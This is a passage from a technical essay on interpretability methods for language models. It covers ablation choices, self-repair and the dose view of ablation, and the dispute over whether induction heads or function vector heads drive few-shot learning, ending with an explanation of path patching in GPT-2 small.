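$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(X),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $M(X)$ is the normal model's prediction on prompt $X$, $M_a(X)$ is the prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. The vector $a^*$ is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any one of them. No other replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower average loss. If zeros do more damage than $a^*$, Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing, since both replacements delete the same information.

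Across attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, tested on indirect-object prompts, the median component's loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of its loss from resample ablation and 33.0% of its loss from mean ablation. By this standard, even mean ablation overstated the median component's importance about threefold.

The ranking of components was less sensitive to the ablation method. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resample, 0.825 for mean and 0.590 for zero. Mean and resample values may therefore be adequate for finding important components but not for estimating the size of their effects.

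Finding $a^*$ requires training. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) starts from the component's mean output on the task and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. It checks the loss on separate validation prompts every 50 steps and stops early if the loss has not improved for 150 steps. It minimizes the model's loss on the task, whereas Li and Janson measure how far the predictions move from the normal model's.

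With optimal ablation, the experimenter must still choose between one vector for all positions and a separate vector for each. Training the vectors separately for the final-position and all-position ablations would give different replacements at T, so the decomposition into final-position, earlier-position and interaction effects would no longer hold. One solution is to train the vectors for the all-position ablation and reuse the one for T in the final-position ablation, though the final-position ablation may then do more damage than necessary.

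A low loss also doesn't show that the component is unnecessary. If a head writes nearly the same useful vector on every prompt in the task, the optimal constant will preserve that vector. The ablation tests only whether the model needs the output to vary between prompts.

### Self-repair at the final position

A replacement that inserts no false information can still mislead, because later components may compensate for the head's missing output. When they do so at the final position, an ablation there understates how much the head was adding to the logits.

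McGrath and colleagues studied this in the language model Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one attention layer or MLP layer at a time and compared every later layer's direct effect before and after. In two detailed examples, ablating an attention layer made a later one contribute more to the model's top answer, and later MLPs, which had been lowering that answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they offset about 70% of the reduction in the logit, so ablating a layer that had directly added 1.0 would lower the logit by about 0.3.

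These are all final-position ablations. McGrath and colleagues replace a layer's output at the last token, T, and read the logits there, so the residual stream at every earlier position is unchanged. Later attention layers can respond only to changes in the queries, keys and values at T. The 70% is therefore evidence about same-position routes. It also describes whole layers, which contain many heads, so it doesn't predict how much of a single head's effect the model would restore.

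For single heads, Rushing and Nanda define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit, measured relative to the average logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. For their example of a head that directly adds 0.5, the formula gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

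Researchers ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on one million tokens of its training data. For many heads, ablation changed the logit by less than the head's direct effect. The size of this gap varied widely from token to token, and in some cases the model did better without the head. They also remark that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, though they didn't test this systematically.

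Some of the repair needs no response from any later head or MLP, because it comes from the final normalisation, called LayerNorm in these models. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the normalisation factor falls from $S$ to $S'$, which amplifies everything that remains. For a head whose output affects only the final stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

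Even a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 matters. If the correct token's logit is 10 above a rival's, the first term adds 0.2 to the logit difference.

Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head in the last layer of the smaller Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. These percentages don't measure the size of the amplification. Across many layers, LayerNorm could account for about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% and treat the average as a rough guide. They advise either holding the normalisation factor fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

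### The same gap under all-position ablation

Rushing and Nanda replace a head's output with its output on another token sequence, and their description doesn't restrict the replacement to one position. Without that restriction, the gap between the logit change and the direct effect has a different meaning for most heads.

Let $D$ be the amount by which the ablation lowers the head's direct effect at T, and let the metric be the correct token's logit. A final-position ablation gives the gap $G_{\text{final}} = D - \Delta_{\text{final}}$. For an all-position ablation,

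$$G_{\text{all}} = D - \Delta_{\text{all}} = G_{\text{final}} - (\Delta_{\text{earlier}} + I),$$

where $I$ is the interaction. The gap now includes whatever the head's earlier outputs contributed once its output at T was gone. The invented heads below all have a direct effect of 0.5 that ablation removes.

| Head | $\Delta_{\text{final}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{earlier}} + I$ | $\Delta_{\text{all}}$ | $G_{\text{final}}$ | $G_{\text{all}}$ |
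|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair at T, no effect from earlier outputs | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Repair at T, helpful earlier outputs | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| No repair at T, harmful earlier outputs | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

An all-position ablation would show the same apparent self-repair of 0.3 for the first and last heads, even though the model repairs nothing at T when the last head is ablated. It would also miss the repair of the second head entirely. An all-position gap measures self-repair at T only if the head's outputs at earlier positions have no effect.

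That condition always holds for last-layer heads, so the LayerNorm percentages for Pythia-160M don't depend on which positions the experiment covered. The results for heads in lower layers may combine self-repair with cross-position effects. Repeating the ablation at one prediction position at a time would separate the two.

Even $G_{\text{final}}$ is a net figure. If a later MLP also uses information from the head's output at T, ablating the head removes that MLP's useful contribution, which cancels some of the repair. Comparing each later component's direct effect before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues do, shows which ones changed.

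### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components that seem to compensate for an ablated component were already opposing it in the normal run. Ablation removes the signal they were opposing, so their opposition weakens and the logit partly recovers. The word "repair" suggests instead that these components start to compensate only after the ablation.

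To test this, they vary the signal by degrees. Each prompt asks for a true-or-false verdict on a statement and has a partner with the opposite answer. Suppose a component has the value $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on its partner. Setting it to any value $v$ corresponds to the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 puts it midway between the two answers, and −1 gives it the partner's value. If the component is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is $m = 2$, and setting the component to zero doesn't remove the signal from either statement. The dose is −2 on the true statement, which moves the component past its value on the false one, and +2 on the false statement, which strengthens the original signal.

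The other standard replacements also give uncontrolled doses. The mean over equal numbers of true and false statements gives an average dose of 0, but the dose can be large for a pair whose two values are close together, and the most extreme in the data was 5.1 in size. A donor prompt from the same task gives a dose near +1 if it has the same answer and near −1 if it has the opposite one. Resample ablation therefore produces either almost no change or a full reversal, and averaging over donors can hide this.

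Ahmad and colleagues altered one or two MLP neurons in each of four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters. These neurons carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then measured the contributions of 81 later directions, including single neurons and parts of attention heads. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the dose between −1 and +1. In 52 of these cases, it changed in the opposite direction to the altered neurons' contribution, as the argument predicts. In GPT-2 small on indirect-object prompts, the contributions of seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach also changed roughly linearly, all in the opposite direction to the ablated heads' contribution.

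The lines also predicted the results at doses the researchers had left out of the fit, although these lay between doses they had used. A component that switches on only after an ablation would be unlikely to produce a straight line through the normal run, so this is good evidence that the components they tested don't behave that way. The results don't rule out such behavior elsewhere, and the main experiments cover one task with the answer read at one position.

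They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes they audited. This is consistent with the larger figure from Rushing and Nanda, because deleting a signal tends to shrink the stream, but replacing it with its opposite doesn't necessarily do so.

The dose formula also suggests that, in all-position ablation, one replacement vector may weaken the signal at one token and reverse it at another, because $m$ and $\Delta$ can differ at every position. Before the first token at which the two prompts differ, $\Delta$ is zero, so there is no signal to remove and any change only disturbs the model.

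### Matched controls

A control should reproduce the disturbance caused by the ablation without removing the information under study. One way to do this is to take the replacement outputs from a donor prompt that contains the same relevant information. For example, the previous-token head produces the same output at position 3 in "pen cup jar cup" as in "tea cup jar cup". Replacing the head's outputs at every position in the second prompt with those from the first should therefore leave the preference for "jar" unchanged. If the logit difference still drops, the drop estimates the damage from combining outputs of two prompts.

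Random heads provide a broader comparison. Each random set should match the set under study in the number of heads from each layer, the positions ablated, and the kind of replacement. One random set is not enough, because results can vary widely between sets, as they did across Xu's control sets for Pythia 1B. With 19 random sets, the chosen heads would produce the largest result about one time in 20 even if they were no different from the rest.

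The experimenter should run both ablations on every set of heads, because ablating random heads may also do more damage when it covers all positions. Suppose the chosen head has a final-position effect of 0.8 and an all-position effect of 3.0, a difference of 2.2. If the same difference for random heads is never above 0.4, the chosen head's outputs at earlier positions have an unusually large effect. If it often reaches 2.0, most of the 2.2 could be general damage. The experimenter should also record how much each replacement changes the residual stream, since a random head that writes very small vectors is a weak control.

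Running the same ablation on an unrelated task tests whether it damages the model in general. This control task should have prompts of similar length and a baseline score high enough for a drop to show, but it should not require the information that the head is thought to supply. If the score drops sharply on the main task and changes little on the control, that is evidence that the head has a specific role in the main task. A drop on both is harder to interpret, because a previous-token head, for example, may contribute to both tasks.

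The experimenter should repeat the comparison with several replacement values. If final-position and all-position ablation differ with separate means, with several donors and with an optimal constant, the difference is unlikely to come from one bad choice of value. If the difference appears only with zeros, the head may write a constant vector that later layers depend on. If it appears with donors but not with means, the donors may be supplying false information, and the same-information donor is the best way to check. The random heads need the same set of values, because general damage also changes with the replacement. The studies of attention heads in few-shot learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, show how much these choices can matter.

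## How the choice of positions affects findings about few-shot learning

A few-shot prompt contains worked examples of a task followed by a new query. In "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the examples show that the answer should be an opposite, and the last colon is at the final position, T. Researchers disagree about whether a model learns the task from the examples through induction heads, which are attention heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, or through function vector heads, which carry a representation of the task.

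At the last colon, an induction head can attend to "cold" and "short", because each follows an earlier colon. Copying an earlier answer works in a classification task with a few repeated labels, but it gives the wrong answer here. A function vector head could instead supply something like "give the opposite", which later layers would use to produce "late".

Much of the evidence comes from ablating each kind of head and comparing how much performance drops. Researchers don't all ablate heads at the same positions, and some don't state which positions they used.

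### Function vectors and the score for heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with the residual stream of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They averaged the layer-12 stream at the last token of many antonym prompts, then added this average at the same layer when the model ran on prompts with no examples. The model then produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time, so the stream at that token must contain some information about the task.

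To find the heads that supply this information, they tested each head in three steps:

1. Run prompts that demonstrate a task correctly and average the head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the shuffled prompt with the head's last-token output replaced by the average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

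The head's score is the average rise over many prompts and tasks. In the notation used for ablations, it is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y \mid \bar o_T, \tilde o_{<T}) - P(y \mid \tilde o_T, \tilde o_{<T})\big],$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $\bar o_T$ is the average output from step 1, and $\tilde o$ marks the head's outputs on the shuffled prompt. The earlier outputs are the same in both terms, so the score measures only what the head contributes by writing at T.

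Todd and colleagues computed the function vector for a task by summing the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads, using ten heads in GPT-J. They tested it on six tasks, with queries that the model answered correctly when given ten good examples. Adding the vector at the last token raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled prompts and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy without examples rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

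The vector works when added in the early and middle layers but loses most of its effect in the late ones. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers further computation in later layers rather than directly raising the answer's logit. Most of its effect is therefore indirect, even though they add it only at T.

A head that matters only because later heads read its output at earlier tokens would score zero. Such heads may well exist in few-shot prompts, because the highest-scoring heads attend from T mainly to the answers in the examples. They may therefore carry to T information that heads in lower layers wrote at those answers, in which case the score would identify only the heads that carried it.

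### Comparing the two kinds of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified induction heads from attention weights alone. Each test sequence repeats 50 random tokens, and a head scores highly if it attends from each repeated token to the token after its first occurrence. They identified function vector heads using the score from Todd and colleagues, computed on 26 tasks.

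The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score barely overlap. In seven models, no head is in both groups, and in the other five the overlap is 5 to 15%. But the two scores are correlated, since in most models function vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads rank about as high for function vectors. Ablating a large set of induction heads can therefore remove heads that also carry function vectors.

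To control for this, when Yin and Steinhardt chose heads by one score, they excluded the top 2% by the other. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, this leaves about 20 function vector heads intact when induction heads are ablated. They mean-ablated 1 to 20% of each model's heads and measured accuracy on 19 other tasks, using 100 prompts per task, each with ten examples.

Without the exclusion, ablating function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy the most, but ablating induction heads still lowered it more than ablating random heads. With the exclusion, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function vector heads still lowered it much more. The gap between function vector heads and induction heads widened with model size, and in the smallest model their effects were similar.

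Yin and Steinhardt also measured the token-loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens on 10,000 passages. On this measure the pattern reversed, and in models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating function vector heads, although the gap shrank in larger models. They conclude that the two metrics measure different phenomena, and that earlier researchers overestimated the role of induction heads in few-shot learning mainly because they used token loss.

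### The positions behind the two measures

Yin and Steinhardt write that they replaced each head's output with its average over their task data, but they do not state at which positions. To measure token loss, they must have ablated heads at more than the last position, because an ablation at the last token of a text cannot affect the loss at the 50th token. For few-shot accuracy, their description fits both final-position and all-position ablation, so determining which they used requires their code.

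Kapl and colleagues follow the same protocol and do state the positions. Their experiments compare an ordinary model of 3 billion parameters with a looped model and a depth-grown model, which starts training with few layers and gains more by duplicating them. The two measurements differ in several ways:

| | Few-shot learning | Token loss |
|---|---|---|
| Positions ablated | The last prompt position, then the newest position at each generation step | Every position |
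| Replacement value | The head's average last-token output on 29 few-shot tasks | The head's average output on natural text |
| Test material | 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt | 10,000 web documents |
| Score | Word overlap with the correct answer (F1) | Average loss at tokens 40–60 minus average loss at tokens 490–510 |

In all three models, ablating function vector heads damages few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads does, but the order reverses for the token-loss score. Yin and Steinhardt found the same reversal.

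Kapl and colleagues' description suggests that Yin and Steinhardt may have used the same positions, but researchers who follow a protocol often change its details. For example, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) cites Crosbie and Shutova as the source of its ablation method, which sets a head's attention scores to minus infinity or to their mean. Crosbie and Shutova instead replace the head's activations with average activations and leave its attention scores unchanged.

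### Why the contrast is hard to interpret

Neither Yin and Steinhardt nor Kapl and colleagues discuss the following problem, which is an inference from the design of the experiments. In Kapl and colleagues' study, the metric and the ablated positions change together. A full comparison would need four measurements:

| | Final-position ablation | All-position ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot performance | Measured | Not measured |
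| Token loss | Not measured | Measured |

The reversal between the two measured cells could come from differences in the metric, the positions, the replacement values, or some combination of these.

Even with the same task and metric, the choice of positions could change which heads look more important. In an invented example, ablating the induction heads lowers the log-probability of the correct answer on a few-shot task by 0.2 at the final position, 1.1 at earlier positions and 1.4 at every position. Ablating the function vector heads lowers it by 1.0, 0.1 and 1.1. The function vector heads look five times as important as the induction heads under final-position ablation, but less important under all-position ablation.

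The depth of the heads makes this kind of result plausible. Yin and Steinhardt find induction heads mostly in the early and middle layers and function vector heads slightly deeper. A head in a lower layer is followed by more heads that could use its output at earlier tokens, and ablating it only at the final position leaves all of those routes intact.

The way researchers select the heads adds to the problem. Function vector heads are, by definition, the heads whose output at T helps most with few-shot tasks, so ablating them at T is likely to show a large effect. Induction heads don't have this advantage because their score reflects only attention weights on random tokens.

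The exclusion control makes this imbalance larger. It removes from the induction set any head in the top 2% by last-token effect, and Kapl and colleagues then test the remaining heads at the last token. One would expect these heads to have a small effect there, even if they are important at earlier tokens. The reverse exclusion removes function vector heads with high attention scores, which doesn't select against a last-token effect in the same way.

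The few-shot result could still have turned out differently. The tasks used for scoring differ from those used for testing. The score also measures the effect of adding information to a prompt that lacks it, whereas an ablation removes information from a prompt that has it. A head can score high but have little effect when ablated if other heads supply the same information. Many heads with modest scores could also have a large effect together.

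If Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads at every position in their few-shot experiments, much of this objection would not apply, because their finding that induction heads matter no more than random ones would account for any contribution from earlier tokens.

Final-position ablation could also underestimate function vector heads. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) describes a head that attends from the last colon to the earlier colons. In a prompt with eight examples, the eighth colon follows seven complete examples, so the residual stream there may already contain a representation of the task. The proposed explanation is that the head copies these representations to T and combines them. This interpretation rests mainly on the head's attention pattern. If it is correct, ablating a function vector head only at T would leave the information that the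 function vector head wrote at earlier colons available for copying.

A result from Llama-3.2-3B also suggests that task information may be spread over many tokens. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* reports that replacing activations at a single position never made the model switch to another task, at any of its 28 layers, even though a simple classifier could identify the task from the activations at those positions with 100% accuracy. Todd and colleagues did induce tasks by changing only the last token, but they used other models and added a vector to the residual stream instead of replacing it. The two results are therefore compatible and suggest that the effect of changing one position may depend heavily on the model and the kind of change.

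### What the experiments still support

Differences between the two measures do not affect comparisons of models on the same measure. When Kapl and colleagues ablate larger shares of the heads, removing induction heads lowers few-shot performance more in the depth-grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The positions, tasks and source of the replacement values are the same for all three models, so the metric cannot explain the difference. The same is true of their token-loss comparison. However, they trained only one model of each type at each size, so differences between training runs could account for some of the gap.

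The few-shot result also supports the narrower claim that, at the positions where the model predicts the answer, it depends more on the outputs of function vector heads than on those of the remaining induction heads. The result does not show whether few-shot learning as a whole depends more on function vector heads, because few-shot learning also includes what both kinds of head write while the model processes the examples.

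Yin and Steinhardt's findings about training mostly don't depend on the ablations. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that become function vector heads have high induction scores earlier in training, but Yin and Steinhardt found no clear case of the reverse. They suggest that induction may help a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes this evidence as correlational, since one score falling while another rises doesn't show that the first behaviour was necessary for the second. Ablating heads in the finished model can't show that either, whether at the final token or at every position.

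### Induction heads ablated across the prompt

An earlier study, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024), provides some evidence for the missing combination of few-shot performance and all-position ablation. Crosbie and Shutova ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They computed average activations from 500 samples of ordinary English, each 3,000 tokens long, and cut these averages to the length of each prompt. They do not explicitly say that they ablated every position, but cutting the averages to the prompt's length makes sense only if they replaced activations throughout the prompt.

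In one of their tasks, the model must decide whether a string of four letters repeats a pair, as in "X H X H". The labels are "Foo" for yes and "Bar" for no, so the model has to learn their meaning from the examples. The table shows accuracy with ten examples. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model and share of heads | Normal | Induction heads ablated | Induction attention blocked | Random heads ablated |
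|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 1% | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, 3% | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| InternLM2-20B, 1% | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 86.9% |
| InternLM2-20B, 3% | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |

The random heads come from the same layers as the induction heads, so depth alone can't explain the difference. In Llama-3-8B, ablating 1% of the heads (about ten) removed most of the model's advantage over guessing.

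To test whether the damage came from losing the induction pattern itself, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked part of their attention. In the letter tasks, they prevented labels, colons and line breaks from attending to the tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. This usually did slightly less damage than full ablation in Llama-3-8B and more in InternLM2-20B. Blocking may do more damage because it makes a head attend more to the remaining tokens, so the head may write misleading information instead of the average that an ablated head would write.

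The effect also appeared in ordinary language tasks. On a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective, ablating 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B reduced the benefit of ten examples by 63.8% when the heads were induction heads and by 11.8% when they were chosen at random. On hate-speech detection, however, ablating induction heads in the same model did not do considerably more damage than ablating random ones.

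These results seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's, but the studies differ in more than the positions they ablate. Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt argue that heads with both functions explain the damage, and when they did not exclude such heads, they also found that ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating random ones. The tasks also differ, since a model can answer "Foo" by copying an earlier label, as an induction head does, but can't translate a new word by copying an earlier translation. Average activations from ordinary English also do not preserve what few-shot prompts have in common, so the ablation may remove more than information about the task.

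Crosbie and Shutova's attention patterns suggest that induction heads are active both at the final position, T, and at earlier tokens. In another of their tasks, the model labels pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The highest-scoring induction head in Llama-3-8B attends from the last colon mainly to the labels, particularly the correct one, which could help the model choose a label at T. It also attends from the last token of "grape" to tokens that followed other fruits earlier in the prompt. This could help the model recognise the kind of pair before T, but it would affect the choice of label only if a later head carried that information to T. The full ablation and the blocking experiment each disrupt both patterns, so neither experiment separates their effects.

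### Off-by-one addition

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) traced how two groups of attention heads work together across positions. They gave models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the examples imply that the answer is 7 instead of the default 6. They mainly studied Gemma-2 9B and found similar groups of heads in three other models.

In Ye and colleagues' account, some previous-token heads act at the answer in each example. At the "3" in "1+1=3", these heads attend to the "=" just before it, where the model was about to predict 2, and record at the "3" that the answer differs from that prediction. At the final "=", heads in later layers, which the researchers call function induction heads, attend to these answer tokens, read this information and add one to the result.

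A study of off-by-one addition tested six function induction heads by replacing their outputs with outputs from a matching prompt that shows ordinary addition. On prompts with 16 examples, accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The study doesn't state the token positions at which the outputs were replaced. The replacement also adds evidence for ordinary addition while removing evidence for off-by-one addition, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the heads supplied no information about the task.

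Ye and colleagues found the previous-token heads by path patching. They replaced one head's output at a time, but only as it affected the values of a function induction head, and a few previous-token heads stood out. This suggests that these heads contribute to the answer, but it doesn't measure what ablating them would do. The account predicts different results for the two groups when the ablated positions change:

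| Heads ablated | Only at the final "=" | Only at earlier positions | At every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Still 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Function induction heads | 6 | Still 7 | 6 |

These are predictions from the proposed circuit, not measurements. They assume that each group of heads acts only at the positions the circuit assigns to it. But a function induction head also produces an output at every earlier "=", and later heads could use that output, so the real results might be less clear-cut.

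If the predictions are correct, an experimenter who ablated heads only at the final position would conclude that function induction heads perform the task and previous-token heads are irrelevant. Ablating them at every position would show that the model needs both. The dispute over few-shot learning could have the same structure, with induction heads preparing information at the examples and function vector heads using it at T.

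The study also shows that a last-token score depends on the tasks used to compute it. In Llama 2 7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the function vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified are all before layer 20, although both sets write task information at T. Ye and colleagues suggest that the later heads may be a special case of function vector heads that the model uses only for multi-step tasks. The score might therefore miss heads that are essential to a task it was not computed on.

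### An experiment that would separate position from metric

The experiment needs to vary only the positions and keep the heads, tasks and metric fixed. It could use Yin and Steinhardt's 19 evaluation tasks and four sets of heads, with each of their two kinds of head selected both with and without the exclusion. The experimenter would ablate each set at the final position, at the earlier positions and at every position, using the same prompts each time.

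Several details affect whether the results would be comparable:

- **Metric:** The log-probability of the first correct answer token avoids the floor of an accuracy score and keeps T fixed.
- **Replacement values:** The experimenter should average each head's output separately for the inputs, the separators and the answers in the examples, with a separate average for T. Kapl and colleagues' last-token average is suitable only at T.
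- **Heads in several layers:** During earlier-position ablation, the experimenter must restore each head's normal output at T.
- **Controls:** The four sets of heads may be spread differently across the layers, so each needs its own matched random sets.

Adding 19 random sets for each of the four would make 80 sets in all. Running three ablations of each set on 1,900 prompts would take 456,000 forward passes for one share of ablated heads, plus 1,900 passes without ablation. This is practical for most of the models in the dispute.

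The comparison still lacks one measurement, which is token loss when the heads are ablated only at the final position. To get it, an experimenter would take each prediction in Kapl and colleagues' two windows and ablate the heads only at the position where the model makes that prediction. The windows contain 42 positions, so a sample of 500 documents would take 21,000 passes for each set of heads.

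A second score would make the selection of heads fairer. The experimenter could run the model on a prompt with shuffled answers and, only at the example answers, replace a head's outputs with those from the correctly labelled version. One-token answers would keep the two prompts aligned. The experimenter could then ablate the high-scoring heads in the same ways as the function vector heads.

If ablating function vector heads hurts few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads, both at the final position and at every position, Yin and Steinhardt's main conclusion would not depend on the choice of positions. If ablating induction heads only at the predicting position also raises token loss more than ablating function vector heads there, the difference in metric would be a good explanation for the reversal. If induction heads instead have a large effect on few-shot tasks through earlier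 positions, neither side of the dispute would be entirely right. Further experiments would then need to test whether function vector heads read the information that induction heads write at those positions, which none of these ablations can show.

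## Isolating a route with path patching

If ablating a head at earlier positions changes the prediction, later heads must have read its output there. The ablation doesn't show which heads read it or whether they used it in their keys or their values. Path patching can show both because it tests one connection at a time. It replaces the output of one head, the sender, only in the input to a chosen later head, the receiver. The rest of the model still gets the sender's normal output.

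*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes indirect-object prompts.

### Four forward passes

Path patching needs two prompts of the same length. The original prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues create the altered prompt by substituting three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The altered prompt has no single correct answer because no name occurs twice.

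1. Run the original prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the altered prompt and store the sender's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt. Hold all other heads at their stored outputs, but let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. Save the receiver's new query, key or value.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the sender back to normal. Replace only the receiver's query, key or value with the saved one, and let everything after it recompute.

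The effect of the route is the drop in the logit difference from the first pass to the fourth. Wang and colleagues average this drop over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third pass blocks every route that runs from the sender through another head to the receiver. The sender can then reach the receiver only along the residual stream, either directly or through the MLPs between them. If the receiver reads a value at position $s$, the saved value is

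$$\tilde v_s = W_V\, N\Big(z_s + (o'_s - o_s) + \sum_m (\tilde m_s - m_s)\Big),$$

where $z_s$ is the stream entering the receiver's layer in the normal run, $N$ is the normalisation step, $o_s$ and $o'_s$ are the sender's outputs on the two prompts, and the sum covers the MLPs in between. The formulas for keys and queries are the same apart from the weight matrix.

Holding the MLPs fixed as well would remove the sum and test a narrower route. Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLPs because they were studying how heads interact, but the MLPs matter for this task. Ablating every MLP except the first lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1.

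Wang and colleagues measure a head's effect on the logits by using the final stream at T as the receiver. They call the result a direct effect, although it includes changes that pass through later MLPs at T. Gould and colleagues exclude those changes from their direct effect, so the two figures can differ for the same head.

### Restricting the test to one position

In the third pass, no head can carry the change to another position, and MLPs and normalisation act on each position separately. Replacing the sender's output at position 5 therefore changes the receiver's query, key and value only at position 5. The experimenter gets the same result by replacing the sender's output at that position alone or by replacing it everywhere and copying only the receiver's input from position 5 into the fourth pass.

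The position patched also determines the type of route tested. A receiver writing at T takes its query from T and its keys and values from T and every earlier position. Patching its key or value at an earlier position therefore tests a cross-position route, while patching its query, key or value at T tests a same-position route.

The fourth pass can still change the receiver's output at positions other than T. For example, a changed key at position 5 can alter the output at position 5 and every later position. To isolate the effect of the receiver's output at T, the experimenter can save that output and insert it at T in one more run.

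### One sentence in GPT-2 small

If each word and the comma count as one token, the example sentence has 14 tokens. The first "John" is at position 4, "went" is at position 5, the second "John" is at position 10, and T is position 14. Wang and colleagues name each head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting from zero, and their explanation runs as follows:

1. At "went", the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 record that "John" came just before.
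2. At the second "John", the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 match the current token to that record and attend to "went". The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend directly to the first "John". Both groups write information about where the first "John" is.
3. At T, the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John" and copy this information. (S stands for the subject, here "John".)
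4. Also at T, the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 use the information in their queries. It steers their attention away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The signal crosses positions twice, from 5 to 10 and from 10 to 14. The last step stays at T.

Wang and colleagues found these steps in reverse order. They started with the final stream at T as the receiver and each head in turn as the sender. Patching any of the three name movers greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased it. They call 10.7 and 11.10 negative name movers because these heads lower the logit of whatever name they attend to.

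They next used the name movers' queries at T as the receivers, and the four S-inhibition heads had the largest effects. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

On average, the S-inhibition heads give 51% of their attention to the second occurrence of the subject. Wang and colleagues therefore patched senders at that position into these heads' values, which identified the two induction heads and the two duplicate-token heads. Patching into the keys added three more heads with less distinct attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), and the duplicate-token heads had the opposite effect to their effect through the values. Ablating a duplicate-token head at an earlier position would combine these opposing effects into one number.

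In the last search, Wang and colleagues patched paths from heads at position 5 to the induction heads' keys and found heads 2.2 and 4.11. Path patching also helped them decide between two explanations of how the induction heads work. Olsson and colleagues had seen evidence in GPT-2 of another induction mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position. The induction head would receive this position through its query at the second "John", without using information stored at "went". Wang and colleagues patched paths from earlier heads to the induction heads' queries at that position and found no significant effect. Ablating the induction heads could not have distinguished the two mechanisms.

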